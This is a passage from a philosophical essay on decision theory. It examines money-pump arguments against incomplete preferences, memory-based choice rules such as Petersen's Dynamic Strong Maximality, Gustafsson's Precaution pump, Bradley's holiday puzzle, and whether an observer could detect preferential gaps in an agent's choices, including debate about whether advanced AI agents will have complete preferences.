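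Condition (b) only narrows down plans that the agent's current preferences already permit, so it never makes the agent choose against a preference, and it always leaves at least one plan. This matters if the agent has mistakenly given up A and can now get only A− or A−−. Thornley's policy excludes both, but under Dynamic Strong Maximality the agent takes A−, the better of the two.

### What Petersen proves

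Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it, and invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. The results below all concern agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences. "Certain" means that the tree contains no chance events and the agent knows the whole tree.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Offers | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
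| 1 | Myopically, by strong maximality | Certain | None | No forcing pump works against it |
| 2 | Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certain | None | A plan is acceptable now exactly when its continuation will be acceptable later |
| 3 | Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertain | Material planning, stable preferences, plan-independent probabilities | The same as Proposition 2 |
| 5 | By backward induction with splitting and Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certain | None | It ends with a strongly maximal result |
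| 6 | By backward induction with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertain | Material planning, stable preferences | The same as Proposition 2 |

Proposition 1 does not depend on memory. In a series of simple exchanges, a myopic agent is required to accept a trade only if it strictly prefers what it would get to what it has. If a chain of required trades left it with something worse than it started with, its preferences would form a cycle, and Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle that contains a strict preference. The result does not protect the agent against the souring pump, which is non-forcing, or against Gustafsson's longer pump, in which the agent looks ahead.

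Proposition 2 is more surprising, since naive choice failed the souring pump in its ordinary form. Bradley notes that under all three choice rules he compares, an acceptable plan remains acceptable when options disappear. But an unacceptable plan may also become acceptable, as the plan for A− does at node 2.

Condition (b) rules out plans that become acceptable only after the agent has started. After each permitted step, the acceptable plans are exactly those that were acceptable at the start and are still possible. The agent can still reconsider its plans at every node, as naive agents do, but it can only switch to a plan that it would have accepted at the start. In the sweetening pump, for example, it might set out for A+ and then keep B. Such an agent can reach all of the strongly maximal results in the tree and no others (Petersen, Corollary 1).

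This also means that the rule is no stricter than it has to be. When preferences are transitive and offers are certain, every result outside the set is worse than some other result in the tree, so a more permissive rule would permit a dominated plan. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* (forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*), addresses permissiveness directly. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, the paper characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences, and contrasts this with the common view that rational choice over time has to be consistent.

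Propositions 3 and 6 extend the results to trees with chance events. Petersen's general model allows imprecise beliefs as well as incomplete preferences, but Petersen uses a single probability function throughout, so all the incompleteness lies in what the agent values. Material planning means that a plan specifies what to do after each possible outcome of a chance event, and that the agent values the plan by weighting those continuations by their probabilities, separately for each of its utility functions. Preferences are stable if the agent ranks the same continuations the same way at different nodes.

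Probabilities are plan-independent if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Without this assumption, a naive agent can make a plan and then abandon it. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed, and the agent can choose between A and A+ if it lands heads. The plan to take A is worse than the plan to take A+ by half a dollar on each function, so before the toss the agent rejects the plan to take A, and after heads it still prefers A+. But if planning to take A+ made heads much less likely, the plan to take A might be better before the toss, while A+ would still be better once the coin had landed heads. A naive agent would then plan to take A and switch to A+ after heads.

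Such cases arise when a predictor decides what to offer an agent based on what it expects the agent to do. Petersen's example is a sequential version of Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this kind. Proposition 6 covers these cases without assuming plan-independent probabilities, because an agent that uses backward induction considers only plans that it would carry out. It rules out any plan that it would abandon after heads, so it may do worse than a resolute agent that could stick to such a plan, but the same is true of a sophisticated agent with complete preferences.

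Petersen gives no separate proofs for resolute agents, since an agent that carries out an acceptable plan avoids a dominated one by construction. When there are chance events, the agent can still have bad luck. The results guarantee only that it does not follow a plan when it could have followed one it strictly prefers, and complete preferences could not guarantee more than this.

The results remove one supposed reason to expect that advanced agents will have complete preferences. An agent that uses such a rule can keep its preferential gaps and still avoid dominated plans, whether it chooses naively, by backward induction or resolutely. The propositions do not show that an agent would adopt the rule, or that it would be rational to let an option affect a choice once it is no longer available. Gustafsson denies that this would be rational. The propositions also do not show whether, over a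 long history, the rule would make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete.

### What the agent has to remember

If an agent's preferences are transitive, it can follow Thornley's policy by remembering only the maximal options among those it has turned down, meaning the ones to which it strictly prefers none of the others. Suppose it has turned down both X and Y, and strictly prefers X to Y. Anything worse than Y is also worse than X, so the policy excludes it because of X alone, and the agent can forget Y. If the agent is indifferent between two maximal options, it needs to remember only one of them.

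The amount the agent has to remember shrinks most when the options fall into separate ranked families. Petersen describes such a case in the discussion section of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Each prospect is a pair (s, c), where s is the family and c is a quantity. The agent can compare two prospects only if they have the same s, and then prefers the one with the larger c. Such an agent has to remember only the best option it has turned down in each family.

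Suppose the two families are the egg and the album, each offered with some amount of money, and that the agent cannot compare an egg with an album, whatever money comes with each. It has turned down, in order, the egg with $3, the album with $5, the egg with $7, the egg with $2 and the album with $1. However many offers it turns down, it needs to remember only two numbers, the least money it may now accept with the egg and the least it may now accept with the album. Here these are $7 and $5, so it may not take the egg with $6, but it may take the album with $5.

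In the original version of the example, a large enough sum would settle the choice between egg and album. Such preferences across families can only shorten the list of options to remember. If the agent strictly prefers the egg with a million dollars to the album with $5, then once it turns down the egg with a million dollars, it no longer needs to remember the album.

Other preferences require a much longer memory. Suppose someone looking for a flat prefers one to another exactly when it is at least as large and at least as close to work, and either larger or closer. She turns down a one-room flat five minutes from work, a two-room flat ten minutes away, a three-room flat fifteen minutes away, and so on. She cannot rank any two of these flats, so she has to remember all of them. If she forgot the two-room flat, she might later accept a worse one with two rooms, twelve minutes away. Remembering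 the other flats would not prevent this, because the new flat is larger than the one-room flat and closer than those with three or more rooms, so she prefers none of them to it. In general, an agent may have to remember as many options as there are in the largest set in which it cannot rank any two.

Without transitivity, the agent cannot safely shorten the list this way. In the earlier example against splitting, the agent strictly prefers Z to Y and Y to X, but has no preference between X and Z. If it turned down Y and Z but remembered only Z, its record would not rule out X, even though it prefers Y to X.

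If its preferences are transitive and offers are certain, an agent can follow Dynamic Strong Maximality by remembering only the best options it has declined, even though condition (b) refers to the plans that were acceptable at earlier nodes. It could instead store the whole tree and work out the acceptable plans again each time, or list every acceptable result at the start and later choose only from that list, but neither is necessary. A result was acceptable at the start exactly when the agent strictly prefers no other result in the tree to it, and each of those other results is either still open or has been turned down. The agent can therefore reach the same verdict by checking a result against the options still open and its list of the best declined options. Under these conditions, Thornley's policy combined with a check on everything still open permits the same choices as Dynamic Strong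 Maximality.

### Remembering options or remembering a plan

A resolute agent needs to remember even less, only its plan, which in the souring pump may be as short as "trade once, then stop". In both pumps it can end with the same results as an agent that remembers what it turned down, so an observer who saw only the results could not tell which method was used.

The two methods differ in how much freedom they leave the agent at later nodes. A resolute agent that planned to get A+ in the sweetening pump has to take it at node 2. An agent that remembers declined options can still choose B, because it did not turn down anything better than B. It can even decide by coin toss at node 2, whereas the resolute agent would have to include the toss in its original plan.

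The difference matters more when a plan goes wrong. Suppose an agent plans to trade A for B and then B for a third prospect, C, but the owner of C withdraws the offer, leaving the agent to choose between B and A−. A resolute agent whose plan did not cover this has to make a new one, and it may take A− if it considers only the options now open. An agent that still remembers A will refuse A−. The same applies in Seamus Bradley's case, where a resolute agent learns of A− only after giving up A. Remembering declined options can guide an agent in situations it never planned for, although it is no longer guaranteed to always have a permitted choice.

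In the sweetening pump, remembering declined options cannot help an agent that keeps A because it does not know about A+. Nothing in its memory would have given it a reason to trade, and a plan made without knowing about A+ would be no better.

Both methods require the agent to retain information from one node to the next, either its plan or its record of declined options. If it lost this information after trading A for B, it would face B and A− as if for the first time, and could take either.

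## May a rational agent let past options count?

An agent that follows a memory rule refuses A− at node 2 of the souring pump because it has already turned down A. Gustafsson thinks A should not affect the choice by then, since the agent can no longer get it. His argument that rationality requires completeness depends on this claim.

### The argument premise by premise

In outline, the argument from the souring pump has four premises:

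1. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between each of them and B.
2. At any node, it is not irrational for the agent to take a maximal option.
3. What it is rational to do at a node does not depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach.
4. If an agent's preferences allow it to reach a dominated result without choosing irrationally at any node, those preferences are defective.

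The first two premises allow the agent to trade A for B. The third implies that only B and A− matter at node 2, so the agent may take A−. The fourth implies that its preferences are at fault.

Gustafsson calls the third premise Decision-Tree Separability. Suppose two people with the same preferences are each choosing between the album and the plain egg. The first was offered this choice with no earlier options, while the second reached it by giving up the egg with a dollar. According to separability, if the first person can rationally take the plain egg, so can the second. The second person must choose as if the egg with a dollar had never been on offer.

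Memory rules deny separability, since they exclude A−, the plain egg, only because of a branch the agent can no longer take. Someone who accepts separability may still keep the album every time, but cannot hold that taking the plain egg at that point would be a mistake.

Seamus Bradley reviews two reasons for accepting separability. Adam Elga finds it odd that what is rational should differ between people who face the same decision with the same current preferences. Brian Hedden holds that what it is rational to do depends only on one's current mental state, which Bradley takes to entail separability. But an agent that remembers turning down A is in a different mental state from one that doesn't, so Hedden's view seems to allow some memory rules.

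Hedden also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each choose rationally end up worse off than if both had cooperated, yet their preferences are not irrational. Perhaps an agent's earlier and later selves are in the same position. Gustafsson replies that the players get into trouble because they want different things. An agent's successive selves have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they should have no difficulty coordinating. (A memory rule would be one way for them to do it.)

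The fourth premise is too strong, because it implies that some complete preferences are irrational. Suppose someone offers you a little more money for each trade you accept, with no limit on the number of trades, but takes it all back and charges a fee if you never stop. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later, so every plan is dominated. Gustafsson therefore condemns only paying for what one could have kept for free. He also holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. The souring pump does not force a loss, so he needs a longer pump.

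### From a possible loss to a forced one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns perfectly well, but the series of choices serves them badly. Making both trades in the souring pump looks like such a case. But Gustafsson argues that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational series must contain at least one irrational choice. People choose one moment at a time, so a requirement that prohibited the series but none of its choices would never keep anyone from completing it.

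Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B at the top and one with B at the bottom. Trading A for B is better on the first ranking, and trading B for A− is better on the second, so neither trade seems irrational, even though both rankings place A above A−. Gustafsson answers that the example assumes myopic choice. Even if the agent expects to keep B, he says, the irrationality of the whole series does not guide the agent at any particular moment.

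One of the two trades must therefore be a mistake. Given separability, it cannot be the second, so it must be the first, which is also the one the agent has reason to regret. Gustafsson further assumes that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. So if trading at node 1 is irrational when the agent goes on to take A−, it is also irrational when the agent goes on to keep B, and the agent must keep A.

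This caution protects the agent in the souring pump, but Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump turns it into a liability. Suppose the agent prefers A to A− and A− to a still worse version, A−−. It also prefers B to B−, but has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. It starts with A and knows that it will receive up to four offers:

- **Node 1.** It can exchange A for A−, which ends the series, or refuse and go on.
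- **Node 2.** It can exchange A for A−−, which ends the series, or refuse and go on.
- **Node 3.** It can exchange A for B, which ends the series, or refuse and go on.
- **Node 4.** It can exchange A for B− or keep A.

At node 4 the agent has no preference, so it might take B−. Refusing B at node 3 could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, but not with anything it prefers to B, so a cautious agent would take B. At node 2 it then chooses between A−− and B, and might take either. Refusing A− at node 1 could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, but not with anything it prefers to A−. So the agent accepts A− at once, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson adds that if small differences in money don't remove the gaps in the agent's preferences, an exploiter can repeat the scheme until the agent pays a large sum at the start.

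Gustafsson shows that his argument works even if an agent that irrationally refused the first offer would have no grounds to trust its later choices. If the agent could reach every node without choosing irrationally, the reasoning about nodes 3 and 4 shows that refusing B is irrational, which contradicts that assumption. If it could rationally reach node 3 but not node 4, it would take B at node 3 and might take A−− at node 2, so refusing A− at node 1 would be irrational, again a contradiction. If it could rationally reach node 2 but not node 3, it would have to take A−− at node 2, and would have done better to accept A−. In every case, refusing the first offer is irrational.

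Separability matters at node 4, where an agent with a memory rule that has refused B will not take B− and so keeps A. This makes it safe to refuse B at node 3, and an agent that refuses the first two offers can end only with A or B. By the same cautious reasoning, the agent should now refuse A− at node 1, because going on might lead to A and cannot lead to anything worse than A−.

### Plans that override a preference

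Gustafsson devotes a section of *Money-Pump Arguments* to resolute choice, because a resolute agent could plan to refuse every offer and keep A. He distinguishes six accounts of how such a plan could work and tests most of them on an agent with circular preferences.

Suppose the academic from the original money pump already holds the full professorship. The dean first offers to make no further offers in exchange for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the academic refuses again, the assistant post. The academic would accept the assistant post if it were offered, because it pays more than the full professorship. Expecting this, the academic would accept the associate post, which is better than the assistant one. The academic therefore pays the $20 at the start, because the full professorship less $20 is better than the associate post. A resolute academic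 would refuse all three offers and keep the full professorship without paying.

On the first account, the academic sticks to the plan while preferring to abandon it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because preferences over final outcomes already reflect everything the agent cares about. David Gauthier defends sticking to the plan on the grounds that it still gives a better result than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant at the last node, where the alternative is the assistant post, which the academic prefers.

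Adopting the plan might instead change the academic's preferences. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, since an agent that has to change its preferences to escape exploitation had something wrong with them. On his definition, an agent that would rank two options on comparing them never had a gap between them. He can therefore reject the objection that a gap is different because an agent can lack a preference until it faces the choice and form one then.

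On a third account, the academic cannot depart from the plan, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that people can usually break their plans. This account and the previous one also add an option to the decision tree, because refusing the first offer while binding oneself, or while changing one's preferences, differs from simply refusing it. The original problem has no such option, and if it did, a large enough penalty could make the option unattractive and put the academic back in the original trap. The objection about the added option has less force against a standing memory rule, because the agent does nothing extra at node 1 that could be penalized.

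### Plans that break a tie

Rabinowicz's account, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, is the closest to the memory rules. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This does not help the academic, who strictly prefers the assistant post at the last node and could keep the full professorship only by acting against that preference. In the Precaution pump, by contrast, the agent has no preference between A and B− at node 4, so it can keep A without acting against a preference. Gustafsson accepts that his main objection to the other form of resolute choice does not apply here, and that the Conservative Approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it.

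He objects that rationality does not require it. Suppose the agent planned at the outset to keep A. It presumably rejected the plan that ends with B− only because another plan led to B, which was better. By node 4 it can no longer get B, so it no longer has that reason to reject B−. Taking B− would make its earlier refusal of B look irrational, but he thinks the choice at node 4 would not itself be irrational, since to hold otherwise would be to let a sunk cost count.

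The comparison with sunk costs is weaker here than in the academic's case. Letting past losses count is usually a mistake because it leads people to give up something they now prefer, such as a free evening, to use a ticket they have already paid for. But an agent that keeps A at node 4 gives up nothing it prefers to A. *There are no coherence theorems* uses this point in its case for adopting a memory rule.

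This establishes that keeping A is reasonable. Gustafsson can accept that, because his argument requires only that taking B− is not irrational. A defender of gaps can insist that taking B− is irrational, given what the agent turned down, or can challenge another part of the argument. On Gustafsson's premises, an agent that knows it always keeps A at node 4 still chooses irrationally when it refuses B at node 3, even though it ends with A and has paid nothing. Those who think an agent may rely on what it knows about its own habits will reject either his assumption that whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent later does, or his view that knowing about the habit makes no difference.

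### Describing the outcomes differently

The remaining two accounts of resolute choice are meant to keep separability by making the past part of what the agent wants. In the first, the agent has a second-order preference for sticking to its plans. Gustafsson answers that if the agent cares about sticking to its plans, that preference belongs among its ordinary ones. This leads to the second account, in which the final outcomes include how the agent reached them.

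On this view, the agent at node 2 of the souring pump is choosing between B and "A− when I could have had A", rather than between B and plain A−. It may strictly prefer B to that outcome. If so, it keeps B because of a preference among options still open, and the past matters only as part of the description of an outcome.

The difficulty is that without some limit on such descriptions, no pattern of choice could ever count against anyone. The academic could pay the dean round after round and explain that a full professorship held after three exchanges is a different thing from one held after none. Gustafsson therefore proposes a principle of individuation. We should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting the one for sure and getting the other for sure. (John Broome's earlier version distinguishes outcomes only if it is rational to prefer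 one to the other. Gustafsson objects that this would merge two outcomes so different that rationality required a gap between them.)

The principle allows some finer descriptions. In an example Gustafsson takes from Broome, someone prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options. These preferences look circular, but staying at home when one could have gone mountaineering may be cowardly, and it is rational to care about that. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and once it lands she no longer wants to give the treat to the other child. Gustafsson explains this by fairness, which is part of the outcome.

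He thinks "when I could have had A" fails the test. At node 2 the agent cannot have A whatever it does, so he does not think it rational to care about having missed it. He also does not think that merely having made a plan gives anyone a reason to care about it. He acknowledges that these are substantive claims about what it is rational to want, and that a purely formal decision theory would not make them. Bradley also rejects this escape for anyone who accepts separability, since the two descriptions differ only in their history.

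An agent can follow a memory rule without the finer description, treating A− as the same prospect whatever came before it and keeping the same preferential gap between A− and B throughout. The rule changes how the agent chooses when it has that gap. Gustafsson's principle of individuation therefore does not rule it out, and to argue against it he has to rely directly on separability.

### The holiday puzzle

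Bradley's holiday puzzle shows what is at stake in premise 2. On Monday you put $50 with one of two holidays, and on Tuesday you choose a holiday. Let A be the safari with the $50 and B the scuba holiday with the $50, and let A− and B− be the same holidays without it. Tuesday's choice is then either between A and B− or between B and A−. Gustafsson discusses a money pump with this structure but sets it aside, because the exploiter might merely end up giving away B in exchange for A. Bradley is concerned with the agent, who can end up without the free $50.

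The puzzle sets three plausible claims against one another:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- It is rationally permissible to take any maximal option.
- It is impermissible on Tuesday to take the box without the money.

Elga and Martin Peterson deny the first claim, and Hedden seems to deny the third. Bradley denies the second but keeps the rest of the usual link between preference and permission. On his view, an agent may not take an option if it strictly prefers another, and it may take any option it weakly prefers to all the others. If an option is maximal but not weakly preferred to all the others, the agent's preferences leave open whether the agent may take it.

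A second layer of rationality, which Bradley calls picking, then applies. Shoppers pick one of several identical soup cans without a reason to prefer it, and how they pick does not matter. But Bradley thinks some ways of picking are more rational than others when an agent cannot rank the options. Putting the money in the safari box commits you to taking that box, much as asserting something commits you to its logical consequences, whether or not you have thought of them. Because the commitment does not depend on a conscious plan, it can cover choices you did not foresee. You have to pick somehow on Tuesday, so Bradley asks, "why not let the picking procedure honour past commitments?"

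Bradley explains how the trouble arises by picturing the agent as a group of advisers, each with one of the complete rankings compatible with the agent's preferences. On Monday they all reject the plan to put the $50 with the safari and then take the scuba holiday, because each prefers the scuba holiday with the money. Once the money is in the safari box, the advisers who most wanted the scuba holiday with $50 can no longer have it. Some of them now favour the scuba holiday without the money, which all the advisers had rejected the day before.

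An agent could avoid this by adopting one adviser's ranking on Monday and following it from then on, roughly as Sarah Moss proposes. Bradley objects that doing so can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose one adviser values three options at 100, 0 and 90, and the other values them at 0, 100 and 90. Neither adviser would choose the third option, but an agent that cannot decide between the advisers might reasonably take it. Bradley's commitments leave that choice open and require the agent to change its attitudes less.

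The proposal does not yet refute Gustafsson, who holds a similar view of gaps. He thinks that when an agent has a gap between two options, taking either is neither rationally permitted nor irrational. His argument needs only the claim that taking either is not irrational. Bradley's rule for picking blocks this argument only if it makes taking the box without the money irrational, and Bradley deliberately leaves open how strong the rule is. If the rule only recommends the other box, as it might, it does not refute premise 2. Bradley defends the rule by its results, since an agent that follows it does not leave free money behind, and argues informally that this holds in cases like the holiday puzzle. Petersen's propositions about memory rules give more general guarantees of this kind.

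### What rationality requires and what capable agents will do

*There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the philosophers' conclusion that rationality requires complete preferences from the AI safety writers' prediction that advanced artificial agents will have them. The arguments for both start with an agent that has a preferential gap between two options and may choose either, but they then need different premises.

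| Premise | Rationality requires completeness | Capable agents will have complete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Options that an agent can no longer reach have no bearing on what it is rational to do | Needed | Not needed |
| Agents with gaps will in fact disregard such options | Not needed | Needed |
| Preferences are irrational if they force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation | Needed | Not needed |
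| Agents will face such situations often enough for the losses to matter | Not needed | Needed |
| Agents that would otherwise lose will complete their preferences, instead of changing how they choose | Not needed | Needed |

Gustafsson argues only for the first conclusion. He says that the likelihood of meeting a money pump doesn't matter to his argument, because whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of their situation. Other considerations also bear on this conclusion. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory so that it can advise people who have them. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, asks whether a separate puzzle, about choice under uncertainty, shows that rationality requires completeness. Someone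 could therefore reject separability and still accept the completeness requirement for other reasons.

Those who make the prediction have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* examines the theorems they cite and finds that none shows this. The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states which axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy, and does not mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. So the prediction has to rest on money pumps, and therefore on the assumption that advanced agents will not use a policy that takes account of options they have turned down.

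An agent can be very good at getting what it wants while violating separability, so we can't assume that capable agents will be rational in Gustafsson's sense and so derive the prediction from his conclusion. In the Precaution pump, an agent that combines caution with a memory rule ends with A or B and pays nothing. Even if Gustafsson is right to call this agent irrational, it has suffered no loss that would give it a reason to complete its preferences.

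## Why one order of offers cannot reveal a gap, and two orders can

An agent that follows a memory rule keeps its preferential gaps, but someone watching it trade may not be able to tell. Suppose it gives up the egg with a dollar (A) for the album (B), and then refuses to exchange the album for the plain egg (A−). An agent that ranked the album first, the egg with the dollar second and the plain egg last would do the same.

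The same reasoning applies beyond eggs and albums. If an agent with transitive preferences knows a finite series of sure offers in advance and reaches an undominated result, some agent with complete preferences would have reached the same result.

### A complete ranking for every undominated result

A completion of an agent's preferences is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every strict preference the agent already has. Let M be the result the agent ends with, and suppose the agent strictly prefers no other result in the tree to M. We can then build, in three steps, a completion that puts M at the top of the results in the tree.

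1. Take the agent's strict preferences and add a preference for M over every other result in the tree.
2. Check that the additions create no cycle. The original preferences contain none, so a cycle would have to use an added preference, which leads from M to some other result X in the tree. From X the cycle must get back to M. Every added preference starts at M, so the way back uses only original preferences, and by transitivity the agent already preferred X to M. But it preferred nothing in the tree to M, so there is no such cycle.
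3. Extend the enlarged set of preferences to a complete ranking. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that this is always possible when strict preferences contain no cycle. With a finite list of prospects one can do it by hand: write down any prospect that has nothing left above it, cross it off, and repeat.

If the agent ends with B in the souring pump, step 1 places B above A and A−. The agent already prefers A to A−, so the ranking from best to worst is B, A, A−. If the agent ends with A−, no completion fits, because every completion keeps A above A−. An observer of a single run can therefore detect a dominated result, but not a gap.

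Step 2 needs transitivity. In the earlier example against splitting, the agent prefers Z to Y and Y to X but has no preference between X and Z. If its only options are X and Z, it may take X, although every completion ranks Z above X. For agents whose preferences need not be transitive, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's more general result that a complete and transitive extension exists exactly when the preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency.

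The completion need not be the ranking of an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose an agent has two utility functions. One assigns 100 to A, 0 to B and 40 to C, and the other assigns 0 to A, 100 to B and 40 to C. Offered only these three options, the agent may take C, since neither A nor B is better on both functions. But it strictly prefers a fair coin toss between A and B to C, because the toss has an expected utility of 50 on both functions. An expected-utility maximiser that ranked C at least as high as A and B could not prefer the coin toss. Someone who saw only the choice of C would not notice this conflict, because the agent was not offered the coin toss.

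Running the same series again does not help the observer either, even if the observer resets the agent after each run to erase its memory of earlier choices. In the souring pump, the agent may then end with A in some runs and B in others, but so could an agent that was indifferent between A and B and preferred both to A−. A similar ranking can be constructed for any tree of this kind by tying all the undominated results at the top and placing the other results below them. This creates no cycle, because the agent does not strictly prefer any result in the tree to a tied one.

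### Two trees with a reset between them

To expose the gap, the observer has to change what the agent gives up. The prospects from the holiday puzzle will do: A and B are the safari and the scuba diving holiday with $50, and A− and B− are the same holidays without it. As before, the agent cannot rank any version of the safari against any version of the diving. The observer uses two trees:

- **Tree 1.** The agent can take A, or go on and choose between A− and B−.
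- **Tree 2.** The agent can take B, or go on and choose between A− and B−.

In tree 1, the agent may turn down the safari with $50 (A) because it does not prefer it to the diving alone (B−). If it does so, its memory rule excludes the safari alone (A−), and it must take the diving. In tree 2, it may turn down the diving with $50 (B) because it does not prefer it to the safari alone. If it does so, it must take the safari. The agent's preferences and the two holidays in the last choice are the same in both trees, but its choice is path-dependent, because the holiday it must take depends on which offer it turned down earlier.

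Each result on its own fits a complete ranking. For tree 1 the ranking could be B, B−, A, A−, and for tree 2 it could be A, A−, B, B−. But no single ranking fits both. Write X ≻ Y if a ranking places X above Y, and X ≿ Y if it places X at least as high as Y. An agent that took B− when it could have had A must rank B− at least as high as A. An agent that took A− when it could have had B must rank A− at least as high as B. So

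B− ≿ A ≻ A−, and therefore B− ≻ A−;

A− ≿ B ≻ B−, and therefore A− ≻ B−.

The two conclusions contradict each other, and indifference does not resolve this because the derivation already allows for ties. A tie between the two bare holidays would explain why the agent took the diving once and the safari once, but not why it passed up $50 both times.

The observer must know that the agent strictly prefers A to A− and B to B−. If the agent did not care about the money, it could be indifferent among all four prospects, which would explain both results without a gap in its preferences.

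The agent does not have to go on, so it may never produce the pair of results that would reveal the gap. If it flipped a fair coin at the first node of each tree, the four combinations below would be equally likely.

| Result in tree 1 | Result in tree 2 | A complete ranking that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A and B tied, then A− and B− tied |
| A | A− | A, A−, B, B− |
| B− | B | B, B−, A, A− |
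| B− | A− | None |

One run of each tree therefore reveals the gap a quarter of the time. With five runs of each tree and a reset after every run, the gap is revealed if the agent goes on at least once in each tree. The chance of that is (31/32)², or about 94 per cent.

Some agents with gaps would never reveal them this way. One that always takes the first acceptable option it sees would end with A and B every time. Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* describes people who cannot compare their options and so choose the one whose worst case is least bad. Indifference curves, each joining equally ranked options, can sometimes describe their choices, although these curves lack the smooth trade-offs of textbook ones. An agent that scored each prospect by the lower of its two utility functions would behave as if it had a complete ranking, whatever order the offers came in.

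An orderly record is weak evidence of an underlying ranking for another reason. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose among three alternatives by a random procedure quite often make transitive choices. They conclude that a record with only a few cycles does not prove that the chooser has a fixed transitive ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

### What the revealing choices cost

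An agent that takes the diving in tree 1 and the safari in tree 2 ends up with both holidays and no money. Taking the first offer each time would have given it the same two holidays plus $100. Neither result was dominated in its own tree, but the two together are worse than another pair the agent could have had.

An agent with a complete ranking avoids this contradiction without any memory, because it settles the comparison the same way in every run. An agent with gaps in its ranking needs memory to avoid it, and the contradiction can appear only because the reset erased the agent's memory of tree 1. If the agent remembered turning down the safari with $50 in tree 1, it could foresee that going on in tree 2 would leave it with no permitted choice, and it would take the diving with $50.

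Advance knowledge can also remove the evidence of a gap. Suppose the agent learns that a fair coin will decide which tree it faces. Planning to go on in either case gives it an even chance of each holiday without money. Planning to take the first offer in either case gives it the same chances with $50 added. The agent strictly prefers the second plan, so before the coin lands it rules out the first, which would have revealed the gap.

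The observer therefore learns about the gap by comparing runs that the agent treats as separate. The agent makes no mistake by its own standards within each run, so the combined loss across runs isn't evidence that it should have chosen differently given what it knew. But a designer who expected to reset an agent often would have some reason to give it a complete ranking, or a fixed way of choosing between options it can't rank.

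### Incomplete, or indifferent and intransitive?

The contradiction rules out a ranking that is both complete and transitive. On Savage's definition, however, the agent would count as indifferent between every version of the safari and every version of the diving, and its preferences would be complete but intransitive.

Mandler (2009) argues in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* that one-shot choices can never show whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has made no judgment between them. He proposes looking at sequences of trades instead. An agent that is indifferent between two options can swap one for the other as part of any sequence without ending up with something inferior. If it has made no judgment between them, swapping can leave it worse off.

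By this criterion the agent has a gap between the two holidays, because without a memory rule it could lose $50 by swapping the safari for the diving and back. The agent need not have made any of these trades, because the criterion concerns which trades would be safe. The memory rule prevents the loss, but the agent would not need the rule if it were indifferent in Mandler's sense.

### One sequence of actions or every decision problem

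The difference between one tree and two explains a disagreement between Thornley and Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, in an online discussion of the Caprice Rule. Gillen described the rule as picking an undominated policy at the start, at random if there are several, and then following it. He suggested that an agent that did this would be "behaviorally indistinguishable" from one with complete preferences.

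Thornley disagreed, pointing out that an agent following the Caprice Rule could trade A for B, trade B back for A, and then refuse to trade A for B+. If we read each choice separately, the first two trades suggest that A and B are tied. An agent with complete preferences would then have to rank B+ above A and accept the last offer.

Gillen answered that an agent that likes A best could make the same choices, since it need not take the shortest route to A. He thought that an observer who sees one sequence of actions and knows the agent's beliefs about the world could always find a utility function over outcomes that would have produced that sequence.

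For a known tree with sure outcomes, the extension proof supports him. The agent ends with A and prefers neither B nor B+ to it, so a completion can place A at the top. The detour through B costs nothing and needs no explanation. (If each trade carried a small fee, the detour would be dominated and no completion would fit it.)

Thornley was asking about the agent's choices across all decision problems. An agent with a gap can reliably choose A+ over A, yet choose either way between A and B and either way between A+ and B. No complete ranking allows all three. If A and B were tied, A+ would beat B, and if A+ and B were tied, B would beat A. So Gillen is right about any single run, and Thornley is right about the agent's dispositions. The two-tree example shows that an observer may need only two runs to detect the gap.

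The same ambiguity affects resolute agents without gaps. The academic with circular preferences can plan to refuse every offer and keep the full professorship, and in that one run behaves like someone who ranks the full post highest. But if the dean offered only a choice between the full and assistant posts, the academic would take the assistant post. Thornley notes that to represent such an agent, a single utility function would have to rank each of two options above the other, at least if we hold fixed what the preferences are about.

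That proviso also matters for the two trees. If we count "the diving alone, after refusing the safari with $50" as a separate prospect, a complete ranking can fit both results. Gustafsson's principle for individuating outcomes would rule out counting it separately.

### What an agent may do, must do and does

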